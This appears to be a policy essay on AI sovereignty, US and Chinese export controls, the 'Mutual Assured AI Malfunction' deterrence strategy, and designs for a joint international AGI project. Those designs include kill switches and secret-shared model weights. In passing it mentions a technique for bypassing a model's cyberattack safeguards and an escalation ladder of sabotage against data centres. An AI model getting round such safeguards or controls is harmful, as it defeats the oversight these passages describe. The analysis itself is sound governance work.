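*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes sovereignty over AI from sovereignty through AI. A state has sovereignty over AI when it can regulate the systems and companies on its territory. It has sovereignty through AI when it uses the technology to do its own work, such as collecting taxes or defending its borders. A government that needs a foreign company's permission to do this work has lost an important part of its sovereignty, even if its legal authority is intact. The two aims also conflict, because a state often needs the cooperation of the companies it wants to restrain.

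### Sovereignty layer by layer

Sovereign AI is a matter of degree, and a country can be strong in one layer of the technology and weak in the next.

| Layer | What full control would take | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Enough domestic electricity for large data centres | China is expanding its supply much faster than the United States |
| Chips | Domestic design and manufacture | American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them |
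| Data centres | Domestic ownership and operation | The European Union relies on American cloud companies |
| Models | The ability to train, run and update a model at home | Most countries adapt models that American or Chinese developers trained |
| Data | Control over who stores and processes it | Many countries store data at home on systems that foreign firms manage |
| Rules | Laws the state can enforce on suppliers | Every state can legislate, but few can compel a foreign developer |

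A government can also lose control of a model it has paid for. Singh and Sengupta point out that a model needs regular updates and often connects to outside services, and either can reintroduce foreign dependence. A country that trains its own model but has no staff to monitor and retrain it may no longer decide how the model behaves after a few years.

No country controls every layer of the AI supply chain. The United States imports both minerals for chip production and finished chips, and Kratsios conceded in New Delhi that no country can realistically be fully self-sufficient. He recommended that countries adopt the best available components, which in his view are American, while their own companies catch up. This advice suits American exporters, but most governments do roughly what he recommends.

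### Four programmes and their chips

The American programme consists mostly of private spending. Kratsios said the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly 700 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2026. For comparison, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which would be about 100 billion dollars today. The American programme's weak point is that most of its chips are made in East Asia.

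China has the reverse problem, with plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips. American restrictions keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, out of the country. As of October 2026, the largest Chinese models had been trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk. Chinese developers partly make up for the shortage by designing very large models that activate only a small part of themselves at a time.

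India approved 10,372 crore rupees, roughly 1.2 billion dollars, for its IndiaAI Mission. The four American companies plan to spend about 600 times as much in a single year. By 2025 the mission had tendered for thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, and a further tender added 3,850 more and 1,050 specialised chips from Google. India had data and some computing power, but at that point it had not released its own foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt.

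Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have more money and fewer people to serve. The Saudi state runs a government cloud and owns HUMAIN, a company that develops Arabic models. The Emirates have released open-weight models, including Falcon-180B. In 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, under an agreement with security assurances between the US and Emirati governments. Both states own a good deal of AI infrastructure, but they need American suppliers and the US government's consent to expand it.

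### A planning model of sovereignty and openness

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, tried to calculate how much independence a government should buy. In their model a planner spends a limited budget on four pillars: data (*D*), compute (*C*), models (*M*) and norms (*N*), the last meaning the fit with local languages and values. Each pillar has a level between 0 and 1. For data, compute and norms, spending *x* produces a level of

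1 − exp(−*a·x*),

where *a* measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The first rupees achieve a lot and later ones progressively less.

The model pillar works differently, because a country needs both data and computing power to train anything:

*M* = 1 − exp(−*a·x*) + *θ·D·C*, up to a maximum of 1.

The parameter *θ* measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. A country scoring 0.5 on both gets a bonus of 0.25*θ*, while one scoring 0.9 on compute and 0.1 on data gets only 0.09*θ*. A country that buys chips without preparing data for them therefore wastes much of the money. The sovereignty index *S* is a weighted average of the four pillars.

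The planner also chooses openness, *O*, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign clouds, open models and joint research. Openness brings benefits that taper off, *g*·ln(1 + *k·O*), and an exposure to foreign pressure that grows steadily, *p·O*. The planner maximises

*W* = *α·S* + (1 − *α*)·*g*·ln(1 + *k·O*) − *λ·p·O*,

where *α* is the weight on sovereignty and *λ* is the country's sensitivity to risk. Welfare is highest when the last bit of openness brings as much benefit as harm:

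*O* = (1 − *α*)·*g*/(*λ·p*) − 1/*k*, kept between 0 and 1.

For example, when *α* = 0.7, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and the exposure cost *λ·p* is 0.6, the best openness is 0.25. If contracts with exit clauses and security guarantees halve that cost to 0.3, the best openness rises to 0.75, so the country can cooperate more without giving up its priorities.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that isolation and full openness are rarely the best choice, but the formula alone does not establish this. With the same illustrative numbers, isolation is best when the exposure cost is 1.2 or more, and full openness is best when it is 0.24 or less. The conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous a government believes foreign dependence to be.

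The spending rule is to fund each of the four pillars until another rupee would bring the same gain in any of them, and to stop when that gain falls below *μ/α*, where *μ* is the cost to the economy of raising one more rupee of public money. Old estimates for India put *μ* between 1.54 and 2.17, so with *α* = 0.7 the threshold is 2.2 to 3.1. Idle processors and unused datasets would fall below it. Singh and Sengupta advise India to tie purchases of computing time to datasets in Indian languages, and to adapt models for health, farming and welfare before trying to build a frontier model. They would run sensitive public services on domestic machines but keep importing chips and joining foreign research.

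The Gulf states have cheaper public money and care more about sovereignty, so they can spend more in every area. Their high *α* lowers the best level of openness in the formula, while assurance agreements such as the one behind the Microsoft investment raise it. The recommended policy for them is intermediate openness with strong safeguards.

The bar is more precise than the evidence behind it, since the cost estimates date from 1987 and nobody has measured how much sovereignty each rupee of spending adds. The model also has a structural weakness, because compute spending raises the sovereignty index even when the money buys imported chips, and setting openness to zero does not reduce that compute. A real government that isolated itself would soon be unable to replace its chips. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how to divide a budget than for judging how exposed a country is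 to being cut off.

### Two tests of dependence

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

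Officials were worried about a technique for bypassing the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

The order hit countries that had done what Kratsios recommended. Anthropic had offered Indian companies early access to its advanced models only days before. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with Anthropic, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage. It also reports that the European Commission said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. On 25 June,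 with the order still in force, the American official Jacob Helberg told a summit in Washington that countries should not try to control every layer themselves and urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships instead, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The Commerce Department relaxed some of the Mythos restrictions the next day and lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland also report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration approved.

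The episode confirms that a foreign government can withdraw a model overnight. The damage was limited, though. Anthropic's older models kept running, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and American users lost access too. A national data centre would not have helped customers who reached Fable through Anthropic's service, but an open-weight model on local machines would have kept working. For most countries, keeping an adequate fallback model is a far cheaper safeguard than running a frontier programme.

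Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and on 16 October China proposed export controls of its own. Under the draft, exporters would need a licence for the core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on one of several measures. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that China would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. The requirement to register exports in advance took effect immediately, while the rest remained open for comment.

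The draft exempts technology that is already public, so countries that have downloaded a Chinese model can keep it. Future releases are less certain, although the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. By October, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but four had passed the size threshold, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If the rules take effect as drafted, officials in Beijing will have a say over the release of such models. A country that switched from American to Chinese models after June would still depend on a foreign government for its next upgrade.

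### A Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme

A state with enough money and chips could try to escape dependence by building AGI itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to do this. The US government could probably use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defence, to take over enough computing power to stop private frontier training, although lawyers dispute how far the law extends.

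Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that the United States should lead but think the atomic bomb is the wrong precedent. The Manhattan Project had one secret goal, whereas AGI would be useful in almost every field, so a country benefits most if people throughout its economy learn to use it. They expect a secret military project to concentrate power, lose the public's trust, and turn the competition into a contest of building power stations and data centres, at which China excels. They prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo, with money for education, energy, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, and diplomacy to calm relations with China.

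An Apollo programme would probably spread the benefits more widely, but its proponents do not reconcile its openness with the strong protection against theft they want for the most expensive models. A project that keeps its most important results secret starts to resemble the one they reject.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, and asks how to make one safer if it happens. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or refuse each new training run. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that a system is safe before moving to the next stage. Engineers would report dangerous capabilities through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. Within a year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took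 to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

She also wants the project to be able to give up the race if its researchers cannot make AGI safe. This is the hardest of her proposals to carry out, because Davidson and Hadshar's worry about projects that a government justifies by rivalry applies here. Board members would know when they voted that they could stop the American project but not a Chinese one.

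### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Rival programmes might hold each other back even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that these programmes already do, through what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

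Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a state to sabotage a rival that is close to superintelligence. It would have reason to do so even if it expected the rival to lose control of the system, because that would endanger everyone. They also think sabotage would work, because spies can get into most AI companies and large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has little reason to make a sudden bid for dominance.

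A state carrying out this threat would begin with espionage and could go on to covert sabotage of a rival's AI training. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical strikes on the same targets, and finally to wider hostilities or threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases.

Critics of both a Manhattan Project for AI and a voluntary moratorium argue that satellites would spot a huge government compound in the desert, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They argue that a moratorium without verification would fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

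Critics doubt that states could see enough to make the threat work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is larger than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Rivals could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. Suppose one foreign project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90% of such bids and 10% of ordinary projects. Among 1,000 projects there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually attack an ordinary project.

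MAIM assumes that other states can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium that states would enforce, if necessary, by air strikes on illegal data centres, which relied on the same assumption. An intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks inside an existing data centre might leave other states no time to detect it and act.

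The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single training run obviously crosses the line. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires a red line that others can monitor, a clear warning, and both the ability and the will to carry out the threat. The paper adds that a project must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals while leaving rival states able to monitor and sabotage it. A government that improves its security, as is usually advised, therefore weakens the deterrent.

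The worst possible failure is an accidental war. Bombing a data centre would be a drastic step between the United States and China, and states have mostly carried out such sabotage during wars. Covert sabotage is risky too. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for saboteurs. But engineers could also blame a foreign power for their own software fault, and a leader who believed them might retaliate.

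*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by returning to the central premise that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so governments will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. The practical task is then to make the threats less dangerous. The original strategy proposes that governments tell one another in advance what would provoke each kind of response, build data centres away from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without exposing its secrets.

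If inspections cut false alarms in the example above from 10% of ordinary projects to 1%, about five alarms in six would be correct. But inspections require governments to agree on access, definitions and procedures. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings that no country will fortify its data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The stable version of MAIM therefore requires much of what a treaty would contain. The version without a treaty relies on espionage and guesswork, and its main advantage is that it may already exist.

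This kind of deterrence also leaves most countries out. Few governments could sabotage a frontier project in the United States or China, so the others would have to rely on the two leading powers to restrain each other and would have no say in where the red lines are.

### Risks from abroad

Even the strongest national programme has authority only at home. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States had tested new models with the companies, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. Repairing weaknesses helps against attackers anywhere, but the tests cover only developers that cooperate with Washington, and American prosecutors have little power over a laboratory in a country that will not assist them.

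Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* lists dangers that well-guarded sovereignty gives little protection against, including a pandemic caused by a weapon someone abroad designed with AI's help, a cyberweapon that copies and adapts itself, and a war between the United States and China over superintelligence. A country can prepare for a pandemic by stockpiling vaccines and monitoring disease, but it cannot decide how carefully a foreign developer screens its users.

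The largest states can put pressure on others from outside by withholding chips, imposing sanctions or threatening sabotage. These methods slow a rival down without making it more careful, and they give its government a strong reason to hide its work. Smaller states lack even these options.

Open-weight models are the best protection against being cut off, because nobody can recall a file that users have already downloaded. For the same reason, if a developer in one country released a model that turned out to help people build biological weapons, no other government could withdraw it. Only rules binding the developer before release could prevent the harm, and other countries would need that developer's government to make and enforce them.

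## How a joint international project would work

States that worry about a foreign developer could try to own part of it through a joint project. Most designs would also stop members from training frontier models outside the project. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, and expects many of his specifics to be wrong.

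### The Intelsat for AGI plan

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes China more likely to take part. Other countries and large companies could join later by buying shares.

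Members would need the project's permission for any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also have to let the project check that the run did not produce a model able to automate much of AI research. The largest Chinese models of October 2026 had used about a fiftieth of that much compute, so unless the project lowered the threshold, Chinese laboratories could keep increasing the size of their training runs for some time without crossing it.

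The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

The other founders would need protection in case an American government seized the data centres once AGI existed. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights (its trained parameters) and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to act together to unlock them. Cryptographers can do this with secret sharing. They hide the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five points leave every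 possible key equally likely.

Secret sharing protects a stored model, but a model in use is normally unencrypted in the memory of the chips that run it. The plan also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one way to share such a switch. Each of *M* countries regularly sends a signed message, and the machines run only while at least *N* messages arrive. With nine countries, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines if *N* = 4, but any one could stop them if *N* = 9. A government that physically held the chips might eventually disable the mechanism, but the others would gain some time.

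Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stayed below the training threshold and did not attack members. In return, they would get cheap, restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive a tenth of the project's equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, India would own about 0.9% of the project and Barbados about 0.03%. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

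### Who could pass and block decisions

Votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders together hold 15%, and countries in good standing hold 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to new members. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States alone can pass or block any of them.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company develops the AI, what values it should have, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to enforce the rules. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, which the plan does not specify.

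| Who votes in favour | Share if all 100 points count | Share if only 77 points count | Founders in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 67.5% | 1 of 9 |
| United States and five founders | 61.4% | 79.7% | 6 of 9 |
| United States and seven founders | 65.1% | 84.6% | 8 of 9 |
| All nine founders | 67% | 87% | 9 of 9 |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 32.5% | 8 of 9 |

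If all 100 points count, the United States needs another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15 points in total, so the United States needs all of them if no other country supports it. It needs only five of the other founders if other countries add about 5.3 points. The United States can block any major decision alone, and any four of the other founders can do so together, however small their shares.

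Companies may buy some of the 23 points on sale, but their shares carry no votes, and the plan does not specify whether those shares still count towards the total. If they do not, and companies buy all 23 points, the American share would be 67.5% of the remaining 77 points, just over two thirds. The American share would also be 67.5% on the project's first day if unsold shares did not count.

The rule about six founders would then be the only check on the United States, but the draft treaty omits it. Under the draft, the United States could make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably a drafting error, since the plan elsewhere relies on the rule to constrain American power, but the allies would need to correct it before signing.

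Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions. Adopting a general safety policy for development would take two thirds of the votes, but the United States would run the project from day to day within that policy. This is deliberate, as Forethought argues that a project can bring most of the benefits of international control even if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. Under this arrangement, allies could stop a deployment they thought unsafe more easily than they could stop a training run.

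### What happened to the original Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone. But it wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in the space race, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a network serving only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other nations. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered the globe by 1969.

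The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members, which had to include at least some European votes. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three backed the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

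The United States promised to renegotiate later in return for favourable terms at the start. New Intelsat agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. MacAskill's draft treaty copies this approach and would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

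The promise to renegotiate would be worth less with AGI. In 1964 everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the allies could count on a stronger position later. After an intelligence explosion the American lead might be larger than ever, and the United States would have little reason to give up votes. Forethought acknowledges that a growing lead would make this trade less attractive to the United States.

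AI has more military uses than communications satellites had, and private companies own most of the technology. But the United States now depends on allies for chips and the machines that make them, though it did not depend on them for satellites. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but it could slow negotiations.

Intelsat also faced little competition at first. The Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology and mostly needed domestic communications, so it did not launch its own network until 1971, and that network stayed small. Countries later built national and regional systems, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Competition took some business from Intelsat, but a second AGI project would restart the race that the joint project was meant to end.

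### Four other designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much stricter project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One highly secure facility would do all the world's advanced AI development, and signatories would ban everyone else from training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) likewise pairs the consortium with a global cap on compute. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and make them provably safe before expanding them slowly. If it could not show that a system was safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Every signatory would share the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries.

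Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to this. They expect the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and concede that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several with different ideas. A network of fewer than ten laboratories would reduce that problem but would be harder to secure. The 2023 threshold would affect far more developers now than in 2023, since the largest Chinese models have exceeded it about twentyfold.

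A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share machines that few could afford alone. Such a laboratory would not stop anyone from building AI elsewhere. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a similar project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of the participating states would own a non-profit laboratory with more than a billion euros of resources in its first phase, partly as computing time and engineering help.

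The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously. If these resembled Nvidia's H100 and ran at typical efficiency, a year's allowance would provide roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of MacAskill's threshold. The laboratory expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027 and aims to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Although EFAI is a joint project, it has the purpose of a sovereign programme and increases the number of competing developers.

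In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the F-35 fighter programme is a better precedent than CERN because advanced AI has so many military uses. The United States leads the F-35 programme, and allies pay for different levels of access. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. In Belfield's version for AI, the United States would consult allies and companies, which would have no formal votes but could object or withdraw their money and resources. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it succeeded, and only then absorb the remaining frontier projects.

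Bostrom would leave AI development to one or more companies and let people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. This arrangement would need no treaty and little public money, and it would rely on established property law.

Bostrom argues that ownership of a nationalised American project would be even more unequal than global share ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. However, foreign shareholders would depend on the host government's restraint. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have restored foreigners' access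 to its newest models when Washington cut them off in June 2026. Taxes on the profits would also go mainly to the host country.

| Design | Who builds | Who decides | Frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Contracted companies | The US, with allies on major questions | Members need permission, and outsiders risk losing trade |
| MAGIC | One secure facility | The signatories, by rules still to be written | Banned |
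| CERN for AI | A shared laboratory | The member governments | Continues |
| US-led allied partnership | Companies and governments together | The US, after consulting allies | Continues at first, then joins the project |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Shareholders, under the host country's law | Continues unless governments restrict it |

### Whether a larger lead would buy time

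Supporters of a joint project mainly hope for a lead large enough to let the developers pause. Pooling money and chips could provide one. If rivals' largest training runs grow fourfold every year, a run three times larger than theirs is about nine and a half months ahead, and one ten times larger is about 20 months ahead.

Larger runs would also bring dangerous AI sooner. MacAskill accepts this and would gladly have AGI earlier if its developers had more control over the pace. He reasons that a pause is most useful late in development, when AI systems close to human ability can do much of the safety research. In the example with the tenfold run, the project reaches AGI up to 20 months before its rivals, without delaying them, and can spend those months on safety at this late stage.

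However, rivals may respond by speeding up. If one moves ten months faster, the project loses half its lead and that rival has dangerous AI ten months earlier. A ban on training outside the project would avoid this problem if it covered the rival, and a project with an effective ban would need larger training runs much less.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. If he is right, the months gained would matter less, but the risks of concentrating power in one project would remain.

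### Bureaucracy, leaks and lost innovation

An international body may be too slow or incompetent to run a frontier laboratory. MacAskill would address this by letting the United States make most decisions and having companies do the technical work. Intelsat used a similar structure and achieved global coverage within five years of its founding. But enforcement and withdrawing a country's good standing both count as major decisions in his plan, so four founders could protect a violator they did not want to offend.

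More countries also mean more people who could leak secrets. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, but notes that several Americans did so too. He would place the computers in the United States under American security rules and draw on long experience of sharing intelligence with allies. The strictest rules could include windowless workrooms, a ban on personal devices and intrusive background checks, which would make researchers harder to hire and slow their work.

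A single project leaves thieves fewer targets. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their model to theft. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so a single project is safer if its own risk is below 41%. Its risk may be higher than that. As Forethought points out in its analysis of a single Western project, a more important target attracts earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

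A monopoly also has less reason to try new ideas or to sell its best products widely and cheaply. The project could let several contractors compete, or license its models to many companies to adapt and sell. Belfield compares licensing to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under guard, because the project would have to stop licensed companies from copying the model or giving it dangerous abilities.

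Countries in good standing would share the benefits and own part of the project, but they would have no seat on its board, which is reserved for countries that have made more than 1% of the investment. They would also rely on the members to keep supplying them. This matters more if the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests.

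### The place of China

MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he would encourage China to buy shares. Those shares would give it little power. Even if China bought all 23 points on sale and won over every country that shares the 10 reserved points, together they would have 33% of the votes. They would need more than a third to block a major decision, and the nine founders, with 67%, could outvote them.

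China would therefore have to decide whether trade and profits were worth a permanent minority position. If it refused, it would be excluded from AI-related trade, but that penalty is weaker than it would once have been because American controls already keep the best chips out of the country. An allied project without China could provoke the same hostile response as a merger of Western companies.

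Belfield replies that an allied project would still alarm China less than a purely American one. Washington would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise attack using the project's AI if it first had to win over allies and companies. The project would also have to tell its own members about upcoming training runs and their risks, and could pass some of that information to Beijing. Belfield expects agreements with adversaries to come last, after the project has absorbed the other Western efforts.

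A project that included China would address the rivalry more directly. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but Security Council vetoes could paralyse it. Bostrom adds that if both countries became willing to close their own programmes, they might also accept simpler arrangements, although China might find it easier to give way to an intergovernmental project than to an American company.

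### A narrower monopoly

Most of these objections weaken if the project controls less. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities. The main such ability is automating AI research or chip design, because that could set off an intelligence explosion. Others include designing pathogens.

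Companies could keep building and profiting from other advanced systems. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting, analysing policy or finding terms that both sides of a negotiation can accept. Outsiders would then have less reason to race, since they could use and build much of the most valuable AI themselves. The United States would even benefit if its rivals had some of these tools, because reaching a treaty requires capable negotiators on both sides.

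The monopoly would depend on distinguishing permitted models from forbidden ones, which is hard. A model that programs well is useful to AI researchers whatever its developer intended, and a customer might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with some extra training. MacAskill replies that laws against financial fraud work without listing every kind of fraud, and that only a handful of companies could afford training runs above the threshold. The project could place supervisors inside those companies and test the models at intervals during training. Violators could lose the right to train models, and their staff could go to prison.

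Those penalties would deter a company that could earn plenty from permitted models. They would do less to deter a government that wanted the forbidden ability for itself, and they would not help with a model whose programming skill was both its main commercial attraction and its main danger.

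## World government and the concentration of power

A state that wanted a forbidden AI system badly enough might build it and accept the penalties. A world government, with legal authority over every state, could stop it. No world government has ever existed, and the leaders who called for international oversight in 2026 did not ask for one. But some opponents of global regulation fear it could lead to a world government, and some researchers think the first project to build AGI could become one even if nobody intended it.

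In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A treaty body that only inspects data centres would not be one, because its members could leave or defy it.

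### Consent and gradual growth

In 1795 Immanuel Kant compared states to people who live without law and settle their quarrels by force. He thought reason required states to give up this freedom and join a world republic, as individuals had joined states. But he believed states did not want this, so he settled for a growing alliance of free states that would prevent war without ruling its members. He also feared that if one power absorbed all the others, its laws would lose force as its territory grew, and it would become a "soulless despotism" that finally collapsed into anarchy.

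The atomic bomb convinced many people that an alliance was not enough. The world federalist movement, which flourished after 1945, wanted a federation that could make and enforce its own laws while states kept control of their domestic affairs. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution that would have made world federation an aim of American foreign policy. The Korean War began the next year, and the movement soon lost most of its support.

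The Cold War is evidence against the hope that fear will bring states together. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that all sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He thinks it would be risky to stake civilisation's survival on the optimistic view that governments would have done more if the danger had been greater.

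International bodies could also grow into a government by small steps. The economist Bryan Caplan describes one path in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Governments tire of negotiating a separate treaty for every environmental problem, so they sign one that covers them all and pressure the countries that refuse. An agency able to enforce that treaty would end up running much of its members' economic policy, because most economic activity affects the environment. An agency for AI could expand in the same way once AI is part of most kinds of work. But integration can reverse, as it did when Britain left the European Union in 2020.

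In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition can end only in a world state, which would hold a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. While no authority stands above states, he argued, this struggle leads to wars that become more destructive as weapons improve. States would first come to share rules, then a common society, and then a system of collective security. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that this leaves too little room for human choice. In Shannon's view, a world state is possible but not inevitable, because people can reverse a trend as well as continue it.

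Wendt guessed that a world state was one or two centuries away, and Caplan also thought on a timescale of centuries. If superintelligence arrives in the next decade or two, neither federation nor gradual growth is likely to produce a world government in time to control it.

### Conquest and the first AGI project

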